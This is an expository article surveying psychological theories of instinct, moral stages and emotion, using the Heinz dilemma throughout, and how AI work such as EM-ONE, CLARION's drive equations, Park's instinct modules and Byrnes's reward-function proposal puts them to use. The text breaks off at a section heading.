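# Psychological models of instinct, moral development and emotion in machine commonsense and moral judgement

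## Instinct, moral stages and emotion in psychology, and four ways to use them in a machine

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have often turned to psychology when they wanted a machine to understand people or to tell right from wrong. They have borrowed mainly from accounts of instinct (what people are disposed to do before anyone teaches them), of how moral reasoning changes between childhood and adulthood, and of emotion. This psychology describes human beings, and much of it is older than the computer, so an engineer who wants to use it has to operationalise it, that is, turn its concepts into something that a program can compute or a study can measure.

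One case can illustrate all of these theories. A man's wife is dying. A druggist sells a medicine that might save her, but the man cannot afford it and the druggist will not lower the price. At night the man breaks into the shop and takes the medicine. A psychologist of instinct might explain his act by a protective impulse that he shares with other animals, and by the anger that follows when someone blocks it. A developmental psychologist would be more interested in the people who hear the story, and would compare the reasons a ten-year-old gives for condemning the man with the reasons an adult gives. An emotion theorist would ask why he felt rage at the counter and fear in the dark shop. Some moral psychologists doubt that the reasons people give for their verdict have much to do with how they reached it.

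### Instinct and innate drive

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), began from the usual definition of instinct as the faculty of acting to bring about certain ends without foreseeing them and without having learned how, but he explained such acts without appealing to purpose. A cat chases a mouse because its nervous system makes it respond that way, and it needs no notion of life, death or self-preservation to do so. James held that humans have more instincts than any other animal, contrary to the common view that they have reason instead. They seem free of instinct only because impulses such as curiosity and timidity keep blocking one another. In his view, reason cannot stop an impulse by itself and can only draw an inference that excites an opposing impulse, so the thought of prison restrains someone only if it frightens them. James also counted sympathy as an instinct,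 and observed that danger to someone we love rouses us to defend them, often against all prudence.

William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), thought most definitions of instinct were too narrow because they described only behaviour. He defined an instinct as an inherited disposition to notice objects of a certain kind, to feel a particular emotional excitement on noticing them, and to act towards them in a particular way, or at least feel the impulse to. The word has that sense here. Experience can change what triggers an instinct and how a person or animal acts on it. For example, birds on an uninhabited island show no fear of people until people start shooting, after which they flee at the sight of a person, and an angry adult may reach for a weapon where a child would bite. The emotion stays the same, so McDougall used it to tell instincts apart.

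McDougall paired seven instincts with seven primary emotions: flight with fear, repulsion with disgust, curiosity with wonder, pugnacity with anger, self-abasement with subjection, self-assertion with elation, and the parental instinct with what he called tender emotion. He left out joy and sorrow because he thought they only colour other emotions. Unlike the other instincts, pugnacity in his view has no object of its own, and anything that obstructs another impulse can set it off. He used this to explain morality. A cry of distress arouses the protective impulse, and whoever obstructs that impulse arouses anger. Because the impulse extends from one's own child to any helpless creature, a stranger can feel that anger too, and McDougall took this disinterested indignation to be the root of justice and public law. His account fits the medicine case well. The wife's illness excites the husband's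 impulse to protect, the druggist's refusal obstructs it, and anger gives the husband the energy to break in. A listener who has never met any of them may also be angry with the druggist.

Neither man defined "innate drive"; "drive" became a technical term only after Robert Woodworth took it up in 1918. McDougall came closest when he claimed that instinctive impulses set the ends of all activity and supply its driving power, with the intellect as their instrument. Without them, he wrote, the organism would lie inert like a clock without its mainspring. An innate drive, as later engineers use the idea, is a built-in need or source of reward that pushes an agent towards some outcomes before it has learned anything. A drive such as hunger determines which outcomes count as good for the agent but not how to reach them, whereas an instinct such as a newborn's sucking ties a kind of situation to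 a kind of response. The two often work together. The needs and motives in later catalogues, such as Abraham Maslow's and Steven Reiss's, are closer to drives than to instincts.

McDougall's evidence was thin by present standards. He decided whether an emotion was primary by asking whether the higher animals show something like it and whether it appears in an exaggerated form in mental illness. He complained that other writers used "instinct" as "a cloak for ignorance", but the complaint also applies to parts of his own list. An "instinct of construction", for example, adds little to the observation that children like making things. His account of instinct as a single unit of perception, feeling and impulse has lasted better.

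### From obedience to principle

Instinct theories explain why the husband acts, and McDougall's also explains why onlookers get angry. They are less useful for explaining why a child and an adult judge the same act so differently.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied that difference by telling children stories. In one, retold in Crain's *Theories of Development* (1985), a boy breaks fifteen cups while trying to help his mother, and another boy breaks one cup while trying to steal cookies. Young children tend to think the first boy did worse because he did more damage. From about age ten or eleven, children are more likely to judge by the motive.

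Piaget, in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), traced the younger children's answer to two causes that reinforce each other. Until seven or eight, children hardly separate moral laws from physical ones, so they think boats have to float much as children have to go to bed. Adults also give them commands whose reasons they cannot grasp, and they treat these as facts of nature too. Piaget called this morality of obedience to outside rules heteronomy. It gives way to autonomy, in which rules rest on mutual agreement, as children cooperate with equals. Settling their own disputes makes them keep comparing their point of view with someone else's, and intentions begin to matter to them. Piaget added that the two moralities broadly follow one another without forming definite stages.

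Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who started from Piaget's work, did propose definite stages. In his doctoral research of 1958, he interviewed boys in Chicago aged 10, 13 and 16 about a set of dilemmas, the best known of which is the medicine case. A druggist has discovered a radium drug that might cure a woman's cancer. He paid $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000, and the druggist refuses both a discount and credit, so Heinz steals the drug. The interviewer asked whether Heinz should have done that and why, whether he had violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him. Kohlberg classified the boys' reasons and had little interest in whether they answered yes or no.

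Kohlberg found six kinds of reason, which he called moral stages and grouped into three levels. In the table, the justifications for stages 1 to 5 paraphrase replies that Crain reports. The justification for stage 6 is based on an argument that Crain makes on Kohlberg's behalf, not on an interview.

| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A justification in the Heinz case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1. Obedience and punishment | Authorities permit it and nobody gets punished | Heinz was wrong, because people who steal get punished. |
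| Pre-conventional | 2. Individual interest and exchange | It serves one's own needs, or it is a fair deal | He might as well steal it; his wife could return the favour some day. |
| Conventional | 3. Good relationships | It comes from good motives and meets what family and community expect | He was a good man who wanted to save someone he loved. |
| Conventional | 4. Social order | It fulfils one's duty and upholds the law | He meant well, but if everybody broke the law for a good reason there would be chaos. |
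| Post-conventional | 5. Social contract and rights | It respects rights that any society ought to protect, and fair ways of changing the law | Her life outweighs his property; the judge should uphold the law and punish Heinz lightly. |
| Post-conventional | 6. Universal principles | It follows principles of justice that give everyone equal respect | If the druggist did not know which of them he would turn out to be, he too would put her life first. |

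People at different stages can reach the same verdict. A child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both object that stealing is against the law, but only the adult can explain what laws do for a society. A child at stage 1 can also approve of the theft, because Heinz asked first and took nothing big, so nobody will punish him. People at different stages can also use the same words. Those at stage 4 talk about the right to life too, but they base it on the authority of their religion or group, whereas post-conventional thinkers work out what any society ought to value. A scorer therefore has to follow the argument, and Crain advises anyone who uses the interview to check that independent scorers agree.

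In *The Child as a Moral Philosopher*, Kohlberg (1968) reported on 75 boys whom he and his colleagues had interviewed every three years for twelve years. (Crain puts the core sample at 72.) When one of them, Tommy, was ten, they asked him whether it is better to save one important person or many unimportant ones. He chose the many because together they would own more furniture. At sixteen he talked about what a wife means to her family. Kohlberg concluded that people pass through the stages in a fixed order and skip none, although they may stop at any point, and that about half of a person's thinking is at a single stage whatever the dilemma. He thought people advance when an argument exposes a gap in their position, rather than through biological maturation or direct teaching. For example, a man who thinks everyone must obey the law because society depends on it has to reconsider when someone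 points out that Nazi Germany was a well-organised society.

The top of Kohlberg's scale is its weakest part. In 1968 Kohlberg placed a 24-year-old at stage 6 for saying that a human life has inherent value whether or not anyone values it. By 1983, according to Crain, he had dropped the stage from his scoring manual because he and others could not find people who reasoned that way consistently, and his dilemmas did not separate stage 6 from stage 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* also reports that the research programme withdrew the stage 6 finding. Stage 5 is uncommon too. Simply Psychology's *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* reports that only 10 to 15 per cent of people reach post-conventional reasoning, which covers stages 5 and 6. Critics such as Carol Gilligan also objected that a scale based on boys' talk about justice undervalues care for others.

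### Emotion, intuition and deliberation

Kohlberg treated his subjects mostly as reasoners. Theories of emotion return to the feelings that McDougall had made central, and they differ on what an emotion is.

Theorists of basic emotions hold that evolution left humans with a small set of distinct emotions, each with its own bodily changes and typical expression. Paul Ekman's list has six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Robert Plutchik's has eight. McDougall's primary emotions are an early version of the same idea. The idea appeals to engineers because it gives them a short list of categories. Researchers dispute whether the emotions are as distinct as the lists imply. In a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues concluded that facial expressions vary too much for a face alone to identify an emotion reliably.

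Appraisal theorists, among them Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus, hold that an emotion arises from an appraisal, which is an evaluation of an event against one's goals and standards. The druggist appraises the theft as a loss that someone culpably caused him, and is angry. Heinz's wife appraises the same theft as a rescue, and is grateful, perhaps also afraid for her husband. Heinz may feel relief when he thinks of her and guilt when he thinks of the broken door. Unlike a list of basic emotions, which only names these states, an appraisal theory gives the conditions under which each should occur. The OCC model, which Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988, specifies such conditions for 22 emotions. To predict emotions with an appraisal theory, someone must first know each person's goals and standards.

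Jonathan Haidt argued in a 2001 paper that people mostly reach moral verdicts through fast intuition, a sense of approval or disgust that arrives without any steps they are aware of, and then search for reasons to support the verdict. His best-known evidence comes from interviews about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and without harm. Many people still called it wrong after conceding that each of their reasons failed. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many participants did not believe the assurance that no harm would follow, so they still had a reason. Haidt did allow reasoning a role, chiefly when other people give us their reasons in conversation. If he is broadly right, an answer to Kohlberg's question about Heinz shows how someone defends a judgement and may reveal little about how they came to it. Haidt and his colleagues later sorted the intuitions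 into domains, which they called moral foundations.

Joshua Greene explained moral judgement with two processes, an automatic emotional response and slower, deliberate thought. In a 2001 brain-imaging study, he and his colleagues compared impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, with more personal ones, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man. The more personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. Greene proposed that the emotional response makes people refuse to push, while deliberate thought favours saving more people. A 2008 experiment gave this some support, since a distracting task slowed people's judgements in favour of the greater good but not their other judgements. The response times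 in the original study are weaker evidence, because a 2009 reanalysis by Jonathan McGuire and colleagues traced the pattern to a few of the dilemmas. It is also unclear how the theory applies to the Heinz dilemma, where people might respond emotionally to the burglary or to leaving a woman to die.

### Wants and feelings in prediction and in judgement

Suppose a story contains only the sentence "Heinz broke into the druggist's shop at night." A reader who knows about his wife's illness expects him to take one particular drug, ignore the till and hurry home, and expects the druggist to be furious in the morning. The reader infers all this from commonsense psychology, the everyday knowledge of what people want, feel and will probably do next. A machine without this knowledge can parse the story but cannot work out what is going on.

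Moral judgement draws on the same knowledge. If Heinz had taken the drug to resell it, his movements and the druggist's loss would have been the same, but most people would judge him very differently. The older children Piaget studied needed to know the boys' motives before they could compare the broken cups. Stage 3 reasoning in Kohlberg's scheme consists largely of claims about character and motive, and even the impartial reasoning of stage 6 requires working out what each party would want in the others' place.

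Knowing what people want and feel is not enough for judging or acting well. The druggist understands what Heinz wants and still refuses him. McDougall made a related point with the parable of the good Samaritan. The priest and the Levite who passed by the wounded man may have felt his pain keenly, but the easiest way to end such a feeling is to look away. He thought the Samaritan also had an impulse to protect. Likewise, a system that recognises distress accurately may do nothing useful about it, or may exploit it.

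### Four uses, and how a language model is trained

Researchers have put these theories to work in four ways, and different evidence bears on each.

A theory can be a component of a program. For example, a programmer might give a simulated creature a protective drive, stored as a number that rises when a companion is in danger. This drive competes with hunger and fear to determine what the creature does next. The programmer can test whether the component is useful by removing it and seeing what the program can no longer do.

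A psychological model can provide a set of labels for data. People read thousands of short stories and label each character's motive or emotion from a psychologist's list, and a learning system trains on those labels. This use depends on whether the readers agree with each other and whether the system can label stories that were not in its training data. A list that psychologists have abandoned as an account of the mind might still work tolerably well for this purpose.

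A psychological model can serve as a test. For example, an experimenter gives a machine the Heinz dilemma and scores its reply by Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The score is easy to obtain, but its meaning depends on whether the interview measures the same thing in a machine as in the Chicago schoolboys Kohlberg studied.

Finally, a psychological model can be a hypothesis about what a trained network represents. Researchers look for an internal state that corresponds to, say, fear. A correlation is weak evidence, but the evidence is much stronger if changing that state changes the network's behaviour in the way fear would be expected to.

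Tests and hypotheses of this sort now mostly concern language models, which nobody programs with a theory of emotion or morals. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often billions of them. Developers cut an enormous body of text into words and pieces of words. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training procedure adjusts the values slightly to make the piece that actually follows more probable. It repeats this over trillions of pieces. Picking up something about desperation helps the network predict the end of "Heinz broke in because he was", though no one has defined desperation for it. The text also includes psychology textbooks that cover the Heinz dilemma and the six stages.

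A network at this point will continue any text, kind or cruel. Developers usually train it further to act as an assistant. They show it examples of good replies, then let it produce its own, score these using ratings from people or other models, and adjust the network's numerical values to make high-scoring replies more likely. For mathematics and programming, they can often check the answers automatically. A model's reply about Heinz therefore reflects both the text it learned to predict and the replies its developers chose to reward.

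As it runs, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Researchers can record these numbers, and they sometimes find that a direction in the space the numbers span corresponds to an emotion concept. They call this direction an emotion vector. They can also add the vector to the model's activity and observe how its replies change, which is called steering.

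## Instincts and drives inside cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a program that models the whole mind as a fixed set of interacting parts, such as memory, motivation and action selection. Its designers choose these parts in advance, so they can build in a theory of instinct or emotion. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed that the mind consists of many ways of thinking, including the emotions. His student Push Singh implemented part of this proposal in 2005 as a program called EM-ONE. Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, started instead from a list of built-in drives. He has developed his architecture, CLARION, over about three decades and uses the drives to explain emotion, personality and moral judgement.

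### Emotions as ways of thinking

Minsky's book *The Emotion Machine* (2006) describes a woman, Joan, who hears a car while crossing a street to deliver a report. She sprints across, and only afterwards remembers her injured knee and thinks that a fall could have killed her. Minsky sorts what goes on in her mind into six levels, and the table lists them beside the layers of Singh's program.

| Minsky's level | Joan in the road | Layer in EM-ONE |
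|---|---|---|
| Instinctive reactions | She hears a sound and turns her head. | Reactive |
| Learned reactions | She recognises a fast-approaching car as a danger. | Reactive |
| Deliberative thinking | She works out what to say at her meeting. | Deliberative |
| Reflective thinking | She looks back on her decision to sprint. | Reflective |
| Self-reflective thinking | She is uneasy about arriving late, because she keeps track of her own plans. | Self-reflective (planned only) |
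| Self-conscious reflection | She wonders what her friends would have thought of her. | Self-conscious (planned only) |

The upper levels respond mostly to events inside the mind. For instance, Joan's second thoughts about sprinting are a reaction to her earlier decision. Minsky put inborn drives below all the levels and ideals and taboos above them, and he acknowledged the resemblance to Freud.

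Minsky thought that a mind has many resources and that each emotional state consists in turning some of them on and others off. Someone who gets angry becomes quicker and more forceful, and loses caution and sympathy. Minsky considered calm reasoning another such state, so he saw no sharp line between having an emotion and thinking. His account differs from theories of basic emotions and from appraisal theory.

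Singh, Minsky and Eslick (2004), in *Computing commonsense*, described how a machine could switch between ways of thinking. It would contain many small programs, perhaps millions, and run only some of them at any time. Programs called critics detect trouble, and programs called selectors respond by turning on a different way of thinking. For example, if a critic detects that the machine is failing to predict what will happen next, a selector can make it recall a similar past event. Several critics may fire at once, and in the simplest version the machine uses the selector with the most support. The lowest-level critics react directly to the world, with rules such as following the smell of food when hungry or running somewhere safe when scared. These rules are close to instincts as James described them, since the machine can follow them without any idea of the end they serve. McDougall's pugnacity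 would also fit the scheme, as a critic that detects an obstacle to a goal and turns on a more forceful way of thinking.

At that point many of the critics existed only as English sentences. Singh and colleagues also said they did not regard the architecture as a sufficient model of human reasoning, so one should not read it as a theory they had tested on people.

### Two robots build a table

Singh's doctoral thesis, *EM-ONE* (2005), implemented the reactive, deliberative and reflective layers and tried them on two simulated robots, Green and Pink. Their knowledge of the world consists of short stories in a formal notation. In one story, Green wants a stick that Pink is holding and grasps it. Pink infers that Green wants the stick and lets go. Links between the sentences record which event caused which, so the program can extract several pieces of knowledge from one story: that grasping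 an object is a way to get it, that an onlooker may infer the desire from the grasp, and that someone who knows of the desire may give the object up.

The stories cover physical, social and mental matters together. Minsky explained why this is useful in *PART VI. COMMON SENSE* (2005), a draft chapter of his book. When Charles gives Joan a book, the book moves from his hand to hers, she gains permission to use it, and she may wonder what he wants. A program that records only the movement misses most of what happened. Singh preferred stories to general rules because commonsense rules have so many exceptions, and a story includes the circumstances and somebody's purpose. However, the program must adapt an old story to a new situation, and it may adapt it wrongly.

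The critics adapt the stories to the robot's situation. One reactive critic looks for something that a robot wants to be true but observes to be false, then searches the stories for a character who acted to close the same kind of gap. If it finds one, it gives the robot the intention to do the same with the objects at hand, so a story about attaching a stick to a board can suggest attaching a leg to a table. Other critics, which Singh called metacritics, select which critics run. A metacritic turns on deliberation when a robot has a possible action but has not considered its consequences, and a metacritic can turn on reflection when an action has had an unexpected result.

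In Singh's scenario, Green wants to complete a partly built table. Green thinks of adding a leg, fetches a stick and tries to attach it. The attempt fails because Green has only one arm and cannot hold up the table at the same time. Green realises it needs help and calls Pink, which has been busy with its own projects and missed the attempt. Pink sees Green holding a stick beside an unfinished table, infers that Green is taking the table apart, and starts to pull off a leg.

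Green complains. It works out that Pink has mistaken its intention and did not see the first attempt, so it tries again to attach the stick while Pink watches. Pink now infers the right intention, and that Green expects Pink to hold the table up. Pink lifts the table and Green inserts the leg.

The reactive layer produced the walking, grasping and lifting. The deliberative layer predicted the results of actions and inferred the other robot's goal, and the reflective layer dealt with the mistaken inference. The scenario did not use self-reflection, self-consciousness or a further layer for ideals, because Singh had designed these but not built them. It also did not separate instinctive from learned reactions, which share a layer in EM-ONE.

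The scenario is weak evidence for Minsky's theory of emotion. Singh lists 32 basic kinds of statement that the robots can use, including believing, desiring, helping, hindering and waving at someone, and none is about an emotion. He came closest to emotion when he observed that a different set of metacritics could make the program deliberate before any problem arose, which he compared to worrying. Another set could switch off the upper layers and leave the robot purely reactive. Someone could have tested the theory by building such states and checking whether they resembled human worry or panic, but Singh left love, anger and hope as things the architecture might eventually explain.

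The other limitation is that Singh wrote the critics and a small collection of stories by hand, and chose the vocabulary largely to suit the table task. His thesis lists learning stories and critics from experience, along with methods of evaluation, as future work. To make EM-ONE follow the Heinz case, someone would first have to write stories about illness, prices, locks and police. Singh did show that a program can detect and repair a misunderstanding between two agents if it represents what each has seen and wants. He planned a successor, EM-TWO, but died in 2006.

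EM-ONE also does not explain where wants come from. Green's wish for a table is a given in the scenario, and the only reason Singh suggests for it is that Green may have something to put on the table.

### CLARION's drives

CLARION derives goals from drives. Of its four subsystems, one selects actions, one stores general knowledge, one holds the drives, and one sets goals and regulates the others. Each has an upper level of explicit rules and concepts and a lower level of neural networks, which represents knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. In *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture*, Sun treated drives as implicit and goals as explicit. Drives such as hunger lead the agent to form goals such as "find food" while it is dealing with a situation. Several drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues one goal at a time.

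Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, define drives broadly, as felt needs of any kind that are likely to lead to behaviour. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull had defined a drive more strictly, as a bodily deficit that the right behaviour reduces. Wilson, Helie and Sun do not require this reduction, so curiosity can be a drive even if exploring does not reduce it. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), an outside account, still finds something like Hull's theory in how CLARION chooses goals, because the agent moves on to another goal when the drive behind its current one falls below a threshold.

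Sun, Wilson and Lynch (2015), in *Emotion*, list seventeen primary drives, which they consider largely built in. They group the drives by whether they move the agent towards rewards, away from punishments, or both. They also separate low-level drives, which are mostly bodily, from high-level ones, which are mostly social.

| Direction | Low-level drives | High-level drives |
|---|---|---|
| Towards rewards | Water, food, reproduction | Curiosity, nurturance, achievement and recognition, power and dominance |
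| Away from punishments | Sleep, escape from danger, escape from unpleasant stimuli | Conservation, honour |
| Both | None | Fairness, autonomy, similance, deference, belonging and affiliation |

Similance inclines an agent to imitate others and identify with them, honour to follow social norms and avoid blame, and conservation to keep things in order. Nurturance corresponds roughly to McDougall's parental instinct. This list of drives draws heavily on the needs Henry Murray catalogued in 1938 and on Reiss's later list of motives. An agent can also acquire secondary drives through conditioning or instruction.

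Sun and his colleagues calculate the strength of each drive as follows:

drive strength = universal gain × type gain × individual gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The stimulus measures how relevant the current situation is to the drive. The deficit measures how much the agent lacks what the drive is for, or how strongly it is naturally inclined to pursue it. The universal gain scales every drive, the type gain scales all approach drives or all avoidance drives, and the individual gain scales one drive. The baseline is the strength that remains when nothing in the situation is relevant. Because the stimulus is multiplied by the deficit, an agent that has just eaten will not respond to a cake.

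Wilson and colleagues give sample values for a simpler version with a single gain. For affiliation, the gain is 0.50 and the baseline is 0.20. Suppose a fairly lonely agent, with a deficit of 0.8, sees an acquaintance across the road, a stimulus of 0.5. The drive's strength is 0.50 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.20, or 0.40. With nobody in sight, it would be 0.20.

For food, they use a variant that raises any stimulus below 0.30 to 0.30 and multiplies the result by a gain of 0.95. An agent with a food deficit of 0.8 and no food in view has a drive strength of 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.8, or about 0.23. The minimum matters because a hungry animal has to look for food before it sees any. If a meal appears and the stimulus rises to 0.9, the drive rises to about 0.68.

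The subsystem that sets goals then scores each possible goal by multiplying the strength of each drive by its relevance to that goal and adding the results. Suppose that eating is relevant only to the food drive, with a value of 1, while visiting the acquaintance has a relevance of 1 to affiliation and 0.2 to food, because the acquaintance may offer something to eat. With no food in view, eating scores 0.23 and the visit about 0.45. Once the meal appears, eating scores 0.68 and the visit 0.54. CLARION then chooses a goal at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores and on a parameter, the temperature, that sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent would choose to visit about 90 per cent of the time with no food in view, and to eat about 81 per cent of the time once the meal appears.

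CLARION also uses its drives to explain emotion, whereas LIDA, another architecture, uses feelings and emotions to supply motivation. Sun and his colleagues connect elation with reward and the approach drives, and anxiety with expected punishment and the avoidance drives. Anger arises when other people behave worse than the agent expected and the agent loses out as a result, which raises drives such as fairness. On this account the druggist is angry because he expected customers to pay. McDougall also thought that anger depends on some other impulse, but for him any obstruction of that impulse was enough, while CLARION's account requires an expectation about how people behave.

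Wilson and his colleagues apply the idea to an experiment on racial stereotyping. Participants saw a black or a white face and then identified an object as a gun or a tool. Those who expected to discuss their answers in public made more stereotyped mistakes than those who answered privately. In the simulation, the prospect of an audience is the stimulus for the honour drive, and a participant's general level of anxiety sets the deficit. As the drive grows stronger, the agent at first relies more on its explicit rules, but past a certain point it relies on them less. A very anxious participant in front of an audience therefore relies more on the implicit network and the stereotype.

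### Drives on the footbridge

Moral judgement is a harder test of the drives, because an explanation based on them has to improve on an existing theory. Sun's group simulated three findings from experiments on trolley dilemmas, one of which concerns physical force. In experiments by Greene's group, 31 per cent of people approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, and 33 per cent approved of doing it with a pole. Approval rose to 59 per cent when a switch beside him opened a trapdoor, and to 63 per cent when the switch was far away. Using one's own muscles therefore affected approval much more than touching the man or standing close to him did.

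The second finding is that the effect of force depends on intention. Force matters when harming the man is the means of stopping the trolley, but has little effect when the harm is a foreseen side effect, as when someone running across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch knocks him off. The third is the slowing effect of a distracting task in Greene's 2008 experiment.

Greene's rival theory is that emotion and reason can conflict in moral judgement. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, 2004) reports brain scans of people considering difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding and killing everyone in hiding. Brain areas associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control became active when the greater good required a personal violation of this kind.

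Bretz and Sun (2018), in *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, built a computational model of this conflict theory and another based on human motivation, and compared both with human data. They found the motivational model more accurate. It accounted for the data that researchers had originally used to support the conflict theory and for a wider range of findings.

In principle, a motivational model has an advantage over the conflict theory, in which pushing the man provokes a stronger emotion than opening a trapdoor, but which does not explain the emotion itself. In CLARION, the drives that make an agent look for food or company also affect its verdict on the footbridge case, so evidence from other behaviour can bear on that verdict. For example, care for the five might come from nurturance, and reluctance to push from honour or the drive to avoid unpleasant stimuli.

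By 2018, however, the simple opposition between emotion and reason was a fairly weak alternative to the motivational model. *Dual processes and moral conflict* reports three studies in which people who rejected sacrificing one person for the greater good were less confident, and found the problem harder, when the two considerations conflicted. A demanding second task did not remove this effect. If concern for the greater number came only from deliberation, the second task should have made the conflict less noticeable. The paper argues for a hybrid theory in which fast intuition prompts both answers. Even if the motivational model improves on the older conflict theory, it therefore still needs to be compared with this stronger version.

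### What fixes the numbers

The fit is also less impressive than it may appear, because the model has so many adjustable values. In the footbridge case, if concern for the five has a strength of 0.50, reluctance to push 0.66 and reluctance to open the trapdoor 0.43, and the temperature is 0.2, CLARION's formula for choosing goals gives 31 per cent approval for pushing and 59 per cent for the trapdoor. These figures match the experiment to the nearest percentage point, but the match is not evidence for the model, since anyone can work backwards from the percentages to find strengths that produce them.

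The full architecture has many more parameters to set. With seventeen drives and two possible goals, it has 17 individual gains, 17 deficits, 17 baselines and 34 relevance values, or 85 numbers before counting the shared gains, the temperature and a stimulus value for each drive in each situation. Particular simulations use fewer, and the stereotyping one needs only the honour drive. But a set of trolley experiments often yields only a handful of averages. Bretz and Sun cover a wider range of data, which supports the drives to the extent that one set of values accounts for all of it. Fitting the values to the results about physical force, then using them to predict the results about intention, would be a much stricter test than fitting both.

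Behaviour alone also cannot distinguish some of the values, because doubling an agent's gain for a drive and halving its deficit leaves the drive's strength unchanged. For hunger, an experimenter can measure the deficit independently of the model by the hours since someone last ate. In the stereotyping simulation, participants' anxiety provides a similar measure for honour, provided that general anxiety reflects a need to avoid blame. It is much harder to say how an experimenter would deprive someone of similance.

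CLARION nevertheless depends less on hand-written knowledge than EM-ONE does. Its action networks can learn by trial and error, and it can extract explicit rules from what they learn. However, its designers supply the drives, and the stereotyping simulation had eight fixed rules for identifying objects. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) describes how a pretrained network converts a personality type into baselines and deficits for the predefined drives. The review also reports that researchers have validated CLARION models on data about personality, coping with bullying at school, and performance under pressure. These results give some reason to include motivation in a model of the mind, but much less reason to think that there are exactly seventeen drives or that CLARION lists the right ones, because a model with a different list might have fitted the same data.

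Wilson and his colleagues cite evidence that the drives are largely uncorrelated, which would suggest that the list does not include the same drive twice. Murray and Reiss also compiled their lists for reasons unrelated to CLARION. But Reiss measured motives mainly by questionnaire, while CLARION's drives are supposed to be implicit and hard for people to observe in themselves. The questionnaires are therefore better evidence about what people say they value than about the quantities in the formula.

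Other designers have made different lists of drives. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes an approach, recognisable as the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's PSI theory, that assumes a minimal set of bodily, social and cognitive needs, each of which produces an urge when it departs from its set point. Dörner's theory has a single social need, affiliation, whereas CLARION has separate drives for belonging, deference, similance, honour and more. A longer list makes it easier to fit any result by choosing a convenient drive, and so risks explanations as empty as McDougall's "instinct of construction". According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence*, CLARION's own documentation describes its treatment of motivation as rudimentary.

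### Separate modules for separate instincts

Some researchers would program instincts as distinct modules and leave the rest to a general learning system. Park (2021), in *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a rabbit that had never seen a wolf would die before it learned what to do by trying things at random. Park compared the human neocortex to a large general-purpose memory that evolution added to an already working brain, and proposed to engineer the older, specialised parts one by one.

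In his proposal, reflexes such as sucking and grasping would be trained, and an "artificial hypothalamus" would then hold them fixed. A social module would make the agent look at faces, follow another person's gaze, and treat a friendly tone of voice as a reward. Curiosity would be a weak reward for situations that the agent expects to predict badly. An "artificial amygdala" would switch the whole system between four modes: fight or flight, routine activity, focus, and boredom. Boredom would turn on curiosity. This module is close to Minsky's idea of emotion because it changes how the whole system operates.

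Park planned six experiments to develop and test the design. In one, the agent has a reflex to look at moving objects and must learn when to override it, as trained monkeys can. In the last, a simulated baby grows up in a house with a programmed mother. The experimenter then tells the baby that a red ball is hot and checks whether it avoids the ball as it would after touching it. The paper contains no test of an instinct module. Its only result is for the general learning system, which learned to predict text from a sample of half a million characters, though less well than existing language models.

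Language models have since weakened the case for some of these modules. They learn language from text without babbling, following anyone's gaze or hearing a mother's voice, so a machine can use language without a language instinct. The rabbit argument still applies to robots, which can break themselves or hurt someone before they have learned enough.

In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), Sun proposed a different combination, in which CLARION is connected to a language model. The drives would give the model human-like motivation and autonomy, and CLARION would regulate what it does. He supported the proposal with CLARION's earlier simulations of people, including simulations of moral judgement. Those simulations do not establish how to set the drives in the new system. A language model does not eat, so it has no food deficit to measure, and its designers would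 have to decide what, if anything, would count as a lack of belonging or honour.

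## Social instincts written as reward functions

CLARION's designers specify its drives and how relevant each drive is to each goal. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, would specify only the drives and let an agent learn its goals from them. He wants to work out how human social drives operate, edit them, and write the result into a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent repeats whatever scored well and in time comes to pursue what the rule rewards as goals. Byrnes's proposal is meant for a future AI whose learning algorithms resemble the brain's, rather than for a language model, and nobody has built such an AI.

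### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and learns everything during a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify. These circuits make pain bad, and food good when one is hungry. *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AI, uses this division to explain why humans and squirrels learn such different things with roughly similar learning algorithms. A squirrel's brainstem might send the learning subsystem a reward for burying nuts in autumn, and a human's might send one for high social status.

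The idea has a precedent in a 2016 proposal that evolution built many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes this proposal and praises Byrnes's synthesis of the neuroscience.

Byrnes defines an innate drive as a circuit in the steering subsystem, and a desire as a learned concept that came to seem good in itself because it was active just before a reward. Nobody is born wanting world peace, but someone can learn to want it if thinking about it has been rewarding. The desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward.

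### How a fixed reward can refer to a learned idea

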